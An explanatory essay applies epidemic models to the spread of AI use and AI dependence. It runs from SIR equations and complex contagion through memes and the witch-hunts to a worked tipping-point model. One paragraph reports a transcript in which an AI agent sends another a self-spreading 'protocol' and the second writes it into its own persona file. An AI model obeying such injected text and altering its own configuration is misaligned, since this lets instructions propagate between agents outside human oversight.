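# Can AI spread like a virus through human belief and behaviour? The "cognitive virus" analogy and its limits

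## What does it mean to say that an idea or a habit spreads like a virus?

In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, Ricard Solé, Giulio Ruffini and colleagues (2026) proposed using the mathematics of epidemics to study how AI chatbots spread through society. In their model, people move from little or no use of AI to regular use, and then to a lasting dependence that shows as a loss of ability when the tool is taken away. They argue that past a critical point, a small rise in adoption could make a whole population dependent.

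A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The "cognitive virus" proposal describes LLMs as spreading more like a custom than like the flu. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus*, quotes its definition of cognitive viruses as "culturally transmitted technologies whose spread is promoted by their usefulness", and the contagion-like part is simply that "people learn from other people". *Científicos modelan los LLM como un “virus cognitivo” para estudiar su propagación* (2026), a Spanish-language news report from News Millenium, points out that the analogy does not assume that dealing with AI is harmful in itself.

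When people say that a joke or a dance "went viral", they usually mean only that a lot of people saw it in a short time. Epidemiologists use "contagion" more narrowly, to mean that each case came from an earlier case, at a rate measurable in principle. The mathematics of epidemics relies on that narrower meaning, so a claim about AI has to fit it before the mathematics can be of much use.

### The simplest epidemic model

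Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, began with one infected person arriving in a community. The disease passes by contact, each sick person recovers or dies, and fewer people can still catch it as the epidemic goes on. They wanted to know whether an epidemic stops only when it runs out of people to infect.

Their work underlies what are now known as compartment models, which sort a population into states and give the rates of movement between them. The simplest has three states: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), each a fraction of the whole population. The equations, in the notation of *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, are:

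dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here dS/dt is the speed at which the susceptible fraction changes, and likewise for the other two. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of contacts a person has each day that are close enough to pass the disease on. The recovery rate γ (gamma) is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The product SI is the important term, because a new infection needs a meeting between someone who has the disease and someone who can catch it. If I is zero, none of the three fractions changes.

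The reproduction number comes from the second equation, which can be factored as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the bracket is close to β − γ. *Modelling infectious diseases with herd immunity in a randomly mixed population* shows that infections then grow exponentially, in proportion to e^((β − γ)t), if β is larger than γ, or equivalently if β/γ is above 1. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀ (unrelated to the R for "recovered"). It is the number of people one infected person infects at this stage, passing the disease to β others a day for 1/γ days.

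Suppose β is 0.3 a day and γ is 0.1 a day. An infection lasts ten days on average, and at 0.3 new infections a day each case causes three others, so R₀ is 3. Early on, the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days, and ten cases become roughly 74 in ten days. Now suppose that two thirds of the population is already immune. An infected person still has three contacts that would infect someone without immunity, but on average two of them are with immune people, so each case causes only one other and the number of infected people stops growing. In general, growth stops when the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀.

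If nobody intervenes, the same epidemic peaks when the susceptible share has fallen to one third. About 30% of the population is infected at that moment, and those people go on infecting others while the epidemic declines, so about 94% catch the disease in the end and 6% never do. Kermack and McKendrick concluded that an epidemic can end with susceptible people left over, even if the germ has not weakened, because infected people no longer meet enough of them.

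An idea or a habit can still spread when its reproduction number is below 1. If β were 0.08, R₀ would be 0.8, and 100 cases would cause 80 more, then 64, then about 51, for a total of about 500 before the outbreak died away. Anyone looking for chains of transmission would find many, so real examples of one person passing something to another are weak evidence of an epidemic.

### When one contact is not enough

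In the equations above, every contact has the same chance of passing the disease on, however many came before it. That assumption is reasonable for measles but much less obviously right for a habit, since people often wait to see what others do.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must act before that person does. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, writes the share of adopters in the next round as r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share who have adopted something by time t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower.

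A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before they will. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the first person acts unprompted, which brings the share to 10% and prompts the second, and so on until all ten have acted. If the second person's threshold were 20% instead of 10%, only the first person would act. The two groups are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude, wrongly, that the idea itself was far more contagious in the first group.

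Spread also depends on who knows whom. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough, from complex contagion, in which a person adopts something only after several others reinforce it. Suppose one person adopts a new habit in a circle of six people, each of whom knows only the two beside them. If one contact is enough, the two neighbours adopt it in the first round, the next two in the second, and the person opposite in the third. If everyone needs to see two acquaintances do it first, nobody else adopts it, because no one knows two adopters.

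More starting adopters do not necessarily help. Two people side by side in that circle would still convince nobody, because each of their other neighbours knows only one of them. But if everyone also knew the person two places away on each side, each person would have four acquaintances, many of whom knew one another, and the same pair would win over the whole circle in two rounds.

A "long tie", a link between people whose friends do not know each other, is ideal for spreading a disease because it reaches people who have not yet been exposed. For a complex contagion, it provides only one source of reinforcement, and if it replaces a local tie, people in that neighbourhood lose a source they needed. Centola and Macy found that long ties can slow the spread of complex contagions as thresholds rise. Their examples of complex contagion are risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven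 technologies. To spread from one group to another, these need a wide bridge, meaning several links between the two groups. Wide bridges usually come from clusters of close ties, though according to the review chapter *Complex contagions* (2022) they can also form between distant people on sites such as Facebook.

Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* with 1,528 people recruited through health websites. Each had an anonymous profile and a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies". Participants could not write to their buddies, but they received emails from the study about what their buddies had done. The behaviour was registering for a health forum. Nobody outside the experiment could access the forum or had heard of it, so a buddy's example was the only encouragement to join.

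Centola ran six trials, each with a matched pair of networks of 98 to 144 people. In the clustered network of each pair, a person's buddies tended to be buddies of each other. In the other, random rewiring had removed most of that overlap but left everyone with the same number of buddies. The forum started with one randomly chosen person in each network, and each trial ran for three weeks. On average, 53.77% of people joined in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and the forum spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second signal than after one alone, and a third added a smaller increase. Further signals had no significant effect, though by then few people were left to measure.

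This is good evidence that reinforcement matters, because random assignment rules out the usual alternative explanation, that similar people befriend each other. But it is not evidence of a strict threshold. Each trial began with one person, whose buddies had heard from nobody else, so somebody must have joined after a single signal. Under the two-acquaintance rule from the circle, nobody would have joined after the first person.

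That looseness matters a good deal because it changes which ties help a behaviour spread. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long ties speed up threshold behaviours too, once people occasionally act below their threshold. It advises anyone who wants a behaviour to spread to create long ties rather than introduce friends of friends to each other. Which picture fits AI depends on how often one exposure is enough, which may well differ between kinds of use. Trying a free chatbot once takes almost no effort, but people plausibly need more than one example before they let it write their reports in an office where colleagues might disapprove.

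### Spread from a common source

If everyone in a village drinks from the same contaminated well, the whole village can fall ill in a week without anyone infecting anyone else. This is common-source exposure. In the equations, something like αS replaces the term βSI, where α is the share of still-healthy people whom the well makes ill each day. The new term does not include I, the number of people already ill, so the reproduction number does not apply, or is zero if calculated anyway.

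Isolating patients can end a contagious outbreak but does nothing about a contaminated well, while closing the well ends the outbreak it caused at once. Case counts don't always show which kind of outbreak is under way. A contagion starts small and speeds up, whereas a well that makes 10% of the healthy ill each day gives a village of 1,000 people 100 new cases on the first day, 90 on the second and 81 on the third. But cases from a common source can also speed up if the source grows stronger, as when a company improves its product and advertises it more, so a steep adoption curve fits either explanation.

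Many real situations are a mixture, with new cases arising at a rate of (α + βI)S. A researcher who fits the simple epidemic model to such a mixture will count people infected by the well as infected by other patients, and so will overestimate how contagious the disease is. The cognitive virus proposal is vulnerable to this error. Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) combines the habits of peers, institutional mandates and platform marketing in one transmission rate, but only the first is clearly person-to-person. An employer who installs an AI assistant on every laptop is a common source, like the well. There is still some case for the combined rate, since employers may buy the assistant because so many people already use one, and the mandate would then depend indirectly on the number of users. Finding out how much it depends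 on them requires data, and a single rate doesn't separate this effect from the others.

Software companies offer examples of both routes. Google posts a newsletter about programming tools in its restrooms, and Henley reports that researchers found it effective at getting developers to try the tools. The newsletter is a common source because every reader gets the tip from it. Henley also cites an older finding from research on innovations: mass communication makes people aware of a new thing, but seeing someone they trust use it successfully is much better at persuading them to try it.

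### Three things that might spread

Talk of AI as a virus runs together several different things that could be doing the spreading.

One thing that could spread like a virus is the habit of using AI. A case is then a person who uses AI, and transmission means that one person's use leads another to start. A 2026 study of Microsoft developers by Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva, which Henley summarises, looked at the adoption of Copilot CLI, an AI coding tool. If at least a quarter of a developer's code reviewers had recently used it, the developer's odds of trying it afterwards were 54% higher. Managers had an even bigger effect, but this may not be transmission, because managers can tell developers to use a tool as well as set an example.

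The content that AI produces, including its words, opinions and mistakes, could also spread. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) concerns one version of this, the effect of LLMs on how people talk. Millions of people use the same popular chatbot, so two friends can both pick up a word from ChatGPT without it passing between them. The word does pass between them if one friend gets it from ChatGPT and the other, who has never used a chatbot, picks it up from the first. AI content could therefore in principle spread among people who do not use AI, and the habit of using AI could spread among people who adopt none of its phrases.

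The closest match to a virus is text that leads its readers to pass it on. A chain letter, for example, contains an instruction to send it to ten friends, which is why so many copies exist. Anything whose features affect its rate of copying is a replicator, and writers on culture have long applied this idea to memes, units of culture that pass from mind to mind. With AI, the copying can happen without a human mind. One transcript in *Mind Viruses* (2026) follows two AI agents, which are LLMs set up to act on their own with tools such as files and messages. One sends the other a "protocol" with directions for spreading it, and the second writes the whole text into the file that holds its persona. An ordinary chatbot answer contains no such directions, even if many people read it.

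Three questions can then test any claim that AI spreads like a virus: what do people or machines copy, who passes it to whom, and does each case cause more than one other? If a million people took the same phrase from the same chatbot and never repeated it, the phrase would have been copied but would not have spread from person to person. The third question is harder to apply when people need reinforcement before they adopt something, since a lone adopter may convince nobody while a cluster of adopters convinces a whole office. The number to measure is then how many new adopters a group produces, which depends on who in the group knows whom.

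## Where did the idea of a mind virus come from, and did it hold up?

Researchers applied the mathematics of epidemics to ideas more than a decade before anyone spoke of memes. In *Generalization of Epidemic Theory* (1964), Goffman and Newill used it to describe how ideas pass between people. In *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967), they argued that it fits any process that transmits information within a population, human or not. The textbook *Epidemic Modelling* (1999) traces earlier mathematical work on rumours back to 1948.

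### How a rumour differs from a disease

The mathematicians Daley and Kendall replied in *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964) that a rumour need not behave like a disease, even though the same techniques apply to both. Their model sorts people into ignorants (who have not heard the rumour), spreaders (who are telling it) and stiflers (who know it but have stopped telling it). An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour realises it is old news and stops telling it, so when two spreaders meet, both stop.

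Write x for the fraction of ignorants, y for the fraction of spreaders and β for the rate at which each person meets others. In a large population:

dx/dt = −βxy

dy/dt = βxy − βy(1 − x)

These equations differ from the disease equations only in the last term, which replaces γI. A patient recovers after about ten days regardless of how many other people are ill, but a spreader stops only after meeting people who know the rumour. The share of people who know it, 1 − x, is close to zero at the start.

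The second equation simplifies to dy/dt = β(2x − 1)y. Since x starts near 1, the number of spreaders always grows at first, however small β is, so a rumour has no threshold like the R₀ of 1 for a disease. The number of spreaders stops growing once half the population has heard the rumour, and about 20% of people never hear it, whatever the value of β. If people met twice as often, the rumour would spread and die out in half the time, but the same fifth would never hear it. Even if ignorants took up a dull rumour at only one meeting in ten, about 18% of people would eventually take it up.

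Predicting whether an idea will take off therefore requires knowing why people stop passing it on, as well as how often they start. Unlike a recovered patient, who no longer has the disease, a stifler still knows the rumour, so a belief can be almost universal even when nobody is spreading it any more.

Epidemic models can fit the history of real ideas quite well. *The power of a good idea* applies them to Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to calculate how particles interact, which spread through three communities of physicists after the late 1940s. Some leading physicists preferred their own methods and steered students away from the diagrams, which in the model's terms left fewer people susceptible. The diagrams spread because they made hard calculations easier, so a good fit to an epidemic curve isn't evidence that an idea is false or harmful, or that it has tricked anyone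 into spreading it.

### From memes to viruses of the mind

The rate of spread is an input to the equations. In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) offered a reason why some ideas spread better than others. He coined "meme" for tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots, which pass from brain to brain by imitation as genes pass from body to body. On this view, an idea becomes common because it is good at getting copied, whether or not it benefits the people who hold it.

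In Time's *The Selfish Meme*, Dawkins gives an example of how faithful the copying can be. He was imitating a student's mannerism for his colleagues after dinner when one of them, a philosopher, recognised it as Wittgenstein's and correctly guessed the student's surname. Her parents were philosophers and devoted followers of Wittgenstein.

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins compared memes to viruses, quoting the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who thought that a successful meme uses a brain to spread itself much as a virus uses a cell. Dawkins (1991) developed the comparison more fully in *Viruses of the Mind*, an essay printed in 1993, which gives two conditions that make cells hospitable to viruses and computers hospitable to computer viruses. The medium must copy information accurately, including any mistakes already in it, and it must tend to obey instructions in what it copies. Dawkins thinks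 human brains meet both conditions less well than cells or computers do, but well enough. As evidence of accurate copying, he cites regional accents, which are stable enough for New Yorkers to tell Brooklyn from the Bronx. As evidence of obedience, he cites the gestures that religions prescribe and the fact that most children follow their parents' religion. He adds that crazes for yo-yos and hula hoops pass through schools much as measles does.

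He then lists seven "symptoms" of a mental virus, with religious faith as his example. The most interesting ones protect beliefs from scrutiny. Someone who thinks that belief without evidence is a virtue, or that mysteries are better left unsolved, has a reason not to examine their other beliefs. Such ideas support one another, and Dawkins expects them to spread together. Another symptom is that a person's convictions depend more on birthplace than on evidence.

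That symptom proves less than he wants, because most children also learn from parents and teachers that the Earth goes round the Sun. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, argues that the symptoms are either rather weak protection against criticism or virtues. He adds that Dawkins's theory of knowledge could just as well count as a mind virus.

Dawkins argues that science is not a virus. Good computer programs spread because people evaluate and recommend them, whereas viruses spread "solely because they embody the coded instructions" to do so. Scientists adopt an idea for reasons that survive testing, even if its spread looks like that of measles on a graph. If this distinction is right, the "cognitive virus" of Solé and his colleagues is not a virus, because they define it as a technology whose usefulness promotes its spread. It could still be contagious in the sense that the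 equations describe its spread.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore made the theory more general. Dennett described natural selection as a mechanical procedure that can produce design without a mind to guide it. In *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore argues that memes undergo this procedure because they have heredity, variation and selection. She also thinks nobody needs to prove that memes exist, because they exist by definition if people pass on information when they imitate each other. Blackmore (1999) used the theory to explain why false and even harmful ideas have such power over people, and why a habit like birth control can spread even though it leaves the people who adopt it with fewer descendants.

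Her definition makes memes easy to find, but it is very broad. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, Blackmore describes the "viral sentences" that readers sent to the columnist Douglas Hofstadter, which ranged from a bare "Copy me!" to versions with a curse or three wishes attached. A soup recipe is as much a meme as any of these, yet it contains no instruction to copy it, and people pass it on because they like the soup. Showing that something is a meme therefore doesn't show that it is a virus.

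### Do minds copy ideas?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber denied that culture spreads mainly by copying. Someone who hears a story gets only partial evidence of what the teller has in mind, and combines it with what they already know and expect to build their own version. He argued that one thing is a copy of another only if the original both causes it and supplies the information that makes the two alike. One person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in someone else, but the second laugh isn't a copy, because that person already knew how to laugh.

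Folk tales last for centuries, which would be hard to explain if each retelling were just a slightly faulty copy. With 95% of the details surviving each time, only about 60% would be left after ten retellings. Sperber's explanation is that people's versions tend to move towards forms that are easy to remember or that suit the way human minds work, which he called cultural attractors. If a child forgets that the third little pig used bricks, the next teller will probably put the bricks back, because the story needs a house that the wolf cannot blow down.

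This matters for the virus comparison because selection needs changes that last. Suppose one version of a tale differs from the usual one in eight details. If people copy the tale, they pass on all eight, and a change that helps it spread can become common. If they reconstruct it, the eight might become four, then two, then one, and a helpful change could disappear before it spread. Reconstruction also means that two people can hold similar beliefs without either getting them from the other, a possibility that comes up again with chatbot personas.

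The example of accents is a good reply for at least part of culture. Nothing in the human mind favours the vowels of Newcastle over those of London, so children in Newcastle must get their vowels from the people around them. Reconstruction is more plausible for stories and doctrines, where a hearer can fill a gap by working out what would make sense, and more plausible still for science. In *Updating evolutionary epistemology*, Heintz (2018) recommends that people who study science stop insisting on blind variation and selection and look at how people construct knowledge, while still asking why some beliefs spread and become stable.

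Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the modern study of cultural evolution, put more weight on the learner. People do not take ideas from whoever happens to be nearby. They prefer to learn from successful or prestigious people, and they often follow the majority. In Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity, if a share p of the population has some trait, the share in the next generation is:

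p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here D is the strength of conformity. If D is 0.5, a trait that 60% of one population has rises to 62.4%, while the same trait falls to 37.6% in a population where 40% have it. The trait's content therefore does not determine whether it spreads. Learning from successful people can also explain harmful customs without treating them as parasites. A young farmer who imitates everything about a rich neighbour may copy his drinking as well as his crop rotation.

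It is also hard to say what counts as one meme. Dawkins thought it did not much matter whether Roman Catholicism was a single virus or a group of them, but it matters a lot for calculating a reproduction number. A Lutheran who converts is a new case if Catholicism is one virus, but if each doctrine is a separate virus, the convert already had most of them and has caught only a few more.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, concedes that a "science of memetics" is not worth striving for, but thinks the concept is still useful, just as "predator" is a valuable word even though biologists have no science of predators as such. In his example, physics explains why physicists use E=mc², but not why the equation appears on T-shirts when Newton's F=ma does not, or why most people who repeat it have only a vague idea of what it means. This is a reasonable defence, but of a much smaller claim,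 because Dennett gives up the countable units that an epidemic model needs.

### Parasite or insult?

People also use "virus" as an insult. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why mind viruses are real*, notes that the left and the right each see mind viruses on the other side. He thinks Elon Musk was probably using the term as a weapon when he vowed to destroy the "woke mind virus". Critics add that the metaphor makes people look like gullible victims, and that at best it renames the familiar fact that people get ideas from each other.

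Boudry grants that these worries have some merit, but he and the historian Steije Hofhuis think the idea is worth keeping. They distinguish three senses in which beliefs can be viruses, each building on the one before. The first is the modest claim that some beliefs spread as viruses do. The last, which they consider the most fruitful, is the Darwinian claim that largely blind selection has shaped some beliefs in ways that help them spread, whatever anyone intended.

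The philosopher Ruth Millikan objects to the Darwinian claim. Human minds pursue their own aims and have been shaped by genes, so she sees little reason to expect ideas to acquire a further kind of purpose. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, agree that most ideas do not, and reject the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. They also refuse to call a custom parasitic merely because it is bad for reproduction. That seems right, since birth control would otherwise count as a parasite even though it gives people what they want. They reserve the term for certain systems of false belief that work against their holders' interests.

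Dennett supports these claims with the example of the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, which does not benefit the ant. The fluke understands none of this, but selection has favoured flukes that have this effect, and Dennett sees no reason why it could not do the same for memes. Historians would have to establish whether it ever has.

### The witch-hunts

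*'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) tests the idea of a mind virus on the European witch-hunts. Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for a crime that nobody had committed. The persecutors seem to have been genuinely afraid. Scholars have proposed many hidden motives, including greed, the oppression of women and the need to distract the poor, but none fits the records well. Persecutors rarely got the property of the people they executed, about a quarter of the victims were men, and the trials were so erratic that a coordinated plan seems unlikely.

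Yet the beliefs look as if someone had designed them to keep the trials going. Witches supposedly met at night gatherings called sabbats, so every witch could identify others. They were said to fly there, so the others might live in distant towns. Because witchcraft was an exceptional crime, courts could set aside the usual limits on torture, and under torture suspects confessed and named others.

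In epidemic terms, the effect on a hunt depends on how many further trials each suspect causes. Before the hunts around the German city of Trier, which peaked around 1590, inquisitors had usually been content with up to 20 names from a suspect. One suspect in the Trier region gave 60. If, for example, courts tried one in every 25 people named, a suspect who gave 20 names would cause 0.8 further trials on average, and the hunt would die out. With 60 names, the average would be 2.4, and the hunt would grow. In the small territory of St. Maximin nearby, hunters killed around 500 people, a fifth of the population, according to Hofhuis in ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023). The victims in Trier itself included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

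Hofhuis and Boudry argue that selection then acted on ideas about witches. These ideas varied from place to place, and most led to a few trials or none. The versions that happened to produce enormous hunts also produced news sheets, sermons and treatises, including a handbook by Peter Binsfeld, a bishop from Trier who had taken part. Readers elsewhere learned that sabbats were large and that children could testify about them, and places such as Bamberg and Würzburg later had huge hunts of their own. The people of Trier gained nothing from this. A few decades later, their city records described the hunts with anguish, and Trier never had another on that scale, but by then the ideas had spread elsewhere.

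In *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?* (Nautilus, 2019), the philosopher of science Margaret Farrell objects that calling the beliefs "selfish" only restates that they were self-reinforcing. She suggests conformity as a possible alternative explanation. Perhaps only a few people believed there were witches in their own town and the rest went along, as people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

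Conformity could well explain why few people in a panicking town objected, but not why the beliefs they conformed to were so well suited to producing more trials, as Farrell more or less admits. Her charge of circularity also misses that selection is meant to explain why belief in large sabbats became common when people could just as easily have believed in small ones. Self-reinforcement explains only how a hunt grows once people hold that belief.

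But the evidence for selection is weaker than it seems from the story. Selection requires that some versions of the witch beliefs spread further than others because they caused bigger hunts, which the popularity of witch beliefs alone doesn't show. Hofhuis and Boudry argue for this partly by imagining a Trier whose people believed in small, local sabbats. They think the trials there would have stayed small and attracted less notice. The Dutch province of Holland fits their argument, since people there pictured the sabbat, if at all, as a modest dance with a few witches, and there were few executions. However, Holland presumably also differed from Trier in its courts and politics, and one comparison cannot separate these causes.

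Their treatment of deliberate promotion is also open to question. The friar Heinrich Kramer published a witch-hunting manual, the *Hammer of Witches*, in 1487. It barely mentions the sabbat, and a long lull in persecution followed, which they take to suggest that even a dedicated witch-hunter did not understand what made hunts spread. But printers had produced 28 editions by 1620. In a sample of 553 Central European cities, a first witch trial was more likely when more editions had come out in the previous ten years, and also when nearby cities had recently held trials. The manual acted as a common source, like the contaminated well, while neighbouring cities influenced each other more like patients infecting one another. Neither pattern shows selection, because the data do not record which version of the belief each city held.

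A better test would include details that made no difference to the size of a hunt. People believed, for example, that a goat's hoof or a missing shadow might give the Devil away when he came to seduce a woman. Neither detail would lead an interrogator to more suspects. If writers after 1590 gave more and more space to large sabbats and child witnesses, while hooves and missing shadows stayed about as common as before, that would be good evidence of selection. If all of them became more common together, the popularity of witchcraft as a subject would be enough to explain it, although hooves might also have spread because they were in the same books as the sabbats.

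## How do the epidemic models of AI dependence work?

Two compartment models from 2026 describe how people come to depend on AI, and neither needs a theory of memes or selection. Solé and Ruffini model a population that may lose skills as it hands more of its thinking to LLMs. Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* models people who lose touch with each other as they turn to AI for advice and comfort. In both models, the same society can, under some conditions, settle into either low or high reliance on AI, and escaping high reliance takes more than undoing whatever caused it.

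### Three kinds of people

Solé and his colleagues sort people into three states. Uncoupled people rarely or never use LLMs, and still read books and write on their own. Autonomously coupled people use LLMs regularly but can reason, check the output and work without help. Persistently dependent people do most of their mental work through an LLM and have lost some of those abilities.

Primary describes four routes between these states:

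| From | To | What moves people |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | Autonomously coupled | Peers' habits, institutional mandates and marketing |
| Autonomously coupled | Uncoupled | Abandoning the tool and returning to independent habits |
| Autonomously coupled | Persistently dependent | Handing over mental work until it becomes a habit |
| Persistently dependent | Autonomous again | Deliberate training, rules that require professionals to verify results, or software that makes users think |

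In these models, starting to use an LLM corresponds to infection, and giving it up corresponds to recovery. Unlike someone who has had measles, a person who quits doesn't become permanently immune and can start again. AI use can therefore last indefinitely instead of dying out, as the epidemic does in the simplest model.

Regular use need not lead to dependence. People have always handed some mental tasks to things outside the head, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The proposal separates complementary tools from competitive ones, according to a Russian account of it, *Точка невозврата* ("Point of No Return") (Залавская, 2026). Writing is complementary because it extends memory and makes new kinds of reasoning possible. A calculator is competitive if it makes sums easier but weakens a person's arithmetic. An LLM can be either. If it suggests arguments that a student checks, disputes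 and rebuilds, it is scaffolding, and the student may become better at arguing unaided. If it does the synthesis, evaluation and writing while the student just accepts the result, it is a substitute. Solé and Ruffini therefore say the viral analogy does not imply that people's dealings with LLMs are intrinsically parasitic.

In answers to Primary, Solé said persistent dependence begins when "removing the tool reveals a loss of a previously available cognitive capacity", regardless of how often someone uses the tool. By this definition, a journalist who drafts every article with an LLM is not dependent if they could write just as well without it, but one who uses it less often is dependent if they can no longer structure an article alone.

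This definition is good because researchers can test it, at least if they measured the person's ability beforehand. But it leaves out people who never had the ability. A child who has used a chatbot for every essay since the age of eight has no earlier skill to lose, so strictly the definition doesn't count that child as dependent, although this is probably the case that worries teachers most.

The definition also involves a value judgement. Solé told Primary that he would be cautious about applying it to fields that inherently rely on tools, such as navigation. Yet Залавская gives satellite navigation as an example of a competitive tool, which helps people find their way but weakens their spatial memory. These positions are compatible, because Solé counts only abilities that a person "still has reason to retain". But two researchers with identical test results could then disagree about how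 many people are dependent if they disagree about which skills are worth keeping.

### Why independent thinking might need company

The model's most important assumption is that people find it easier to think independently when others around them do too. According to Solé, schools, workplaces and peers reward independent reasoning and give people practice at it. As more people leave their thinking to AI, those norms and opportunities weaken, and working something out alone starts to feel slow and unnecessary. He told Primary that "less autonomous cognition in the group makes further offloading more likely".

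For example, in an office where everyone writes their own reports, a new recruit can see how colleagues do it and might get a day to write one. If most colleagues produced a report in ten minutes with a chatbot, the manager would probably stop allowing a day, and the recruit would have little choice but to use one too.

Some feedbacks discourage dependence instead. A university that finds chatbots writing most of its students' essays may bring back handwritten exams. If few people can write well unaided, employers may pay more for those who can. In both cases independence becomes more worthwhile as it becomes rarer, whereas the model depends on it becoming harder to maintain. Both kinds of feedback probably exist, and it is not obvious which is stronger.

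### A worked example of a tipping point

A reduced version of the model, for illustration only, shows how this assumption produces a tipping point. It merges the autonomous and dependent users into one group. Let C be the share of people who are coupled to AI, and A = 1 − C the share who are not. Then:

dC/dt = mAC − d·C − rA²C

Social pressure, m, plays the same role as β in a disease model. It is the number of people each user would win over in a month if everyone else were independent. The abandonment rate, d, is the rate at which users quit regardless of what others do (it is unrelated to the d's in dC/dt). The reinforcement rate, r, measures how strongly independent people draw users back to independence. Because the last term contains A², this effect weakens quickly as independent people become rarer.

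Suppose d is 0.1 a month and r is 0.4. When almost everyone is independent, a user quits at a rate of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 a month, so a spell of AI use lasts two months on average. When only a quarter of people are independent, the rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × (¼)² = 0.125, and a spell lasts eight months.

When AI use is rare, it can spread only if users recruit others faster than users quit, so m must exceed 0.5. In general, the threshold is m = d + r, which corresponds to a reproduction number of 1. Mathematicians call this a transcritical threshold.

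In the simplest epidemic models, a disease just above its threshold infects only a few people, but in this model, the share of users climbs to 75% once m passes 0.5. If m is 0.5 and half of the population already uses AI, each user wins over 0.25 people a month, half as many as at the start, because half of the people they meet are already users. But each user quits at a rate of 0.2 a month, which is less than half the original rate. AI use therefore keeps growing until only a quarter of people are independent, when the rates of winning people over and quitting are both 0.125 per user per month.

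If social pressure then falls back to m = 0.45, about 70% of people keep using AI, even though that level would have been too low for its use to take off. The share drops from about 50% to zero only when m falls below 0.4. This lower threshold, m = 2√(rd), is called a saddle-node or fold.

| Social pressure (m) | Outcome if almost nobody uses AI | Outcome if most people use AI | Share of users that divides the two outcomes |
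|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Use dies out | Use dies out | None |
| 0.41 | Use dies out | 60% use it | 37.5% |
| 0.45 | Use dies out | 70% use it | 18% |
| 0.55 | 78% use it | 78% use it | None |

When the pressure m is between 0.4 and 0.5, there are two stable outcomes (bistability), and which one a society ends up in depends on its history. If m rises from 0.45 to 0.55, stays there long enough and then returns to 0.45, the population doesn't return to its original state, an effect called hysteresis.

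Two stable states are possible only if r is larger than d. If reinforcement were only 0.1, the two thresholds would coincide at m = 0.2, and the share of users would rise smoothly from zero as the pressure increased. Primary reports the same condition for the full model, which has two stable states when the reinforcement of autonomy exceeds the rate of abandonment.

### How sudden and how certain is the jump?

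The jump to 75% describes where the population ends up, and getting there can take a long time. If m is 0.51 and 1% of people use AI at the start, the number of users initially grows by a little over 1% a month, and it takes about thirteen years for half the population to become users. Growth is much faster when m is far above the threshold. The rates in this example are invented. *Wielkie modele językowe jako wirus poznawczy*, a Polish account on KopalniaWiedzy.pl, notes that the original model also does not predict how quickly a real society would change.

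The jump also depends on the square in A². If the pull of independent people were proportional to their number, the last term would be rAC. A user would then quit at a rate of 0.3 a month when half of the population used AI, which is faster than the 0.25 a month at which each user wins people over when m is 0.5. AI use would still spread only if m exceeded 0.5, but it would settle at a third of the population when m was 0.55, and reducing the pressure would bring the share back down by the same path. The model would have no bistability or hysteresis, however large r was.

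There is therefore a tipping point only if the support people get from others for thinking independently falls proportionally faster than the number of independent people. This could happen if each person needs the example of two or more independent colleagues, which would make independence a complex contagion while AI use remained a simple one. Solé's verbal explanation fits a proportional effect equally well, and that would produce no tipping point.

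Common sources matter just as much. Suppose that employers and phone makers turn a fraction α of the independent people into users every month, whatever anyone's friends are doing. The equation becomes:

dC/dt = αA + mAC − d·C − rA²C

With α at 1% a month, the range of m with two stable outcomes shrinks from 0.4–0.5 to about 0.38–0.395. Above about 2%, the range disappears. At 3%, the share of users rises steeply, from 21% to 60%, as m goes from 0.30 to 0.36, but it falls back along the same path if m decreases. In this example, lock-in occurs only when almost all adoption comes from the influence of other users.

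The original proposal uses a single transmission rate that mixes common sources with peer influence. This is a problem because a common source weakens the claim that society could be stuck at high AI use because of its own past behaviour. It does not make high use any less likely. With α at 1% and m at 0.45, AI use climbs from a small beginning to about 71%, whereas with peer influence alone it would die out.

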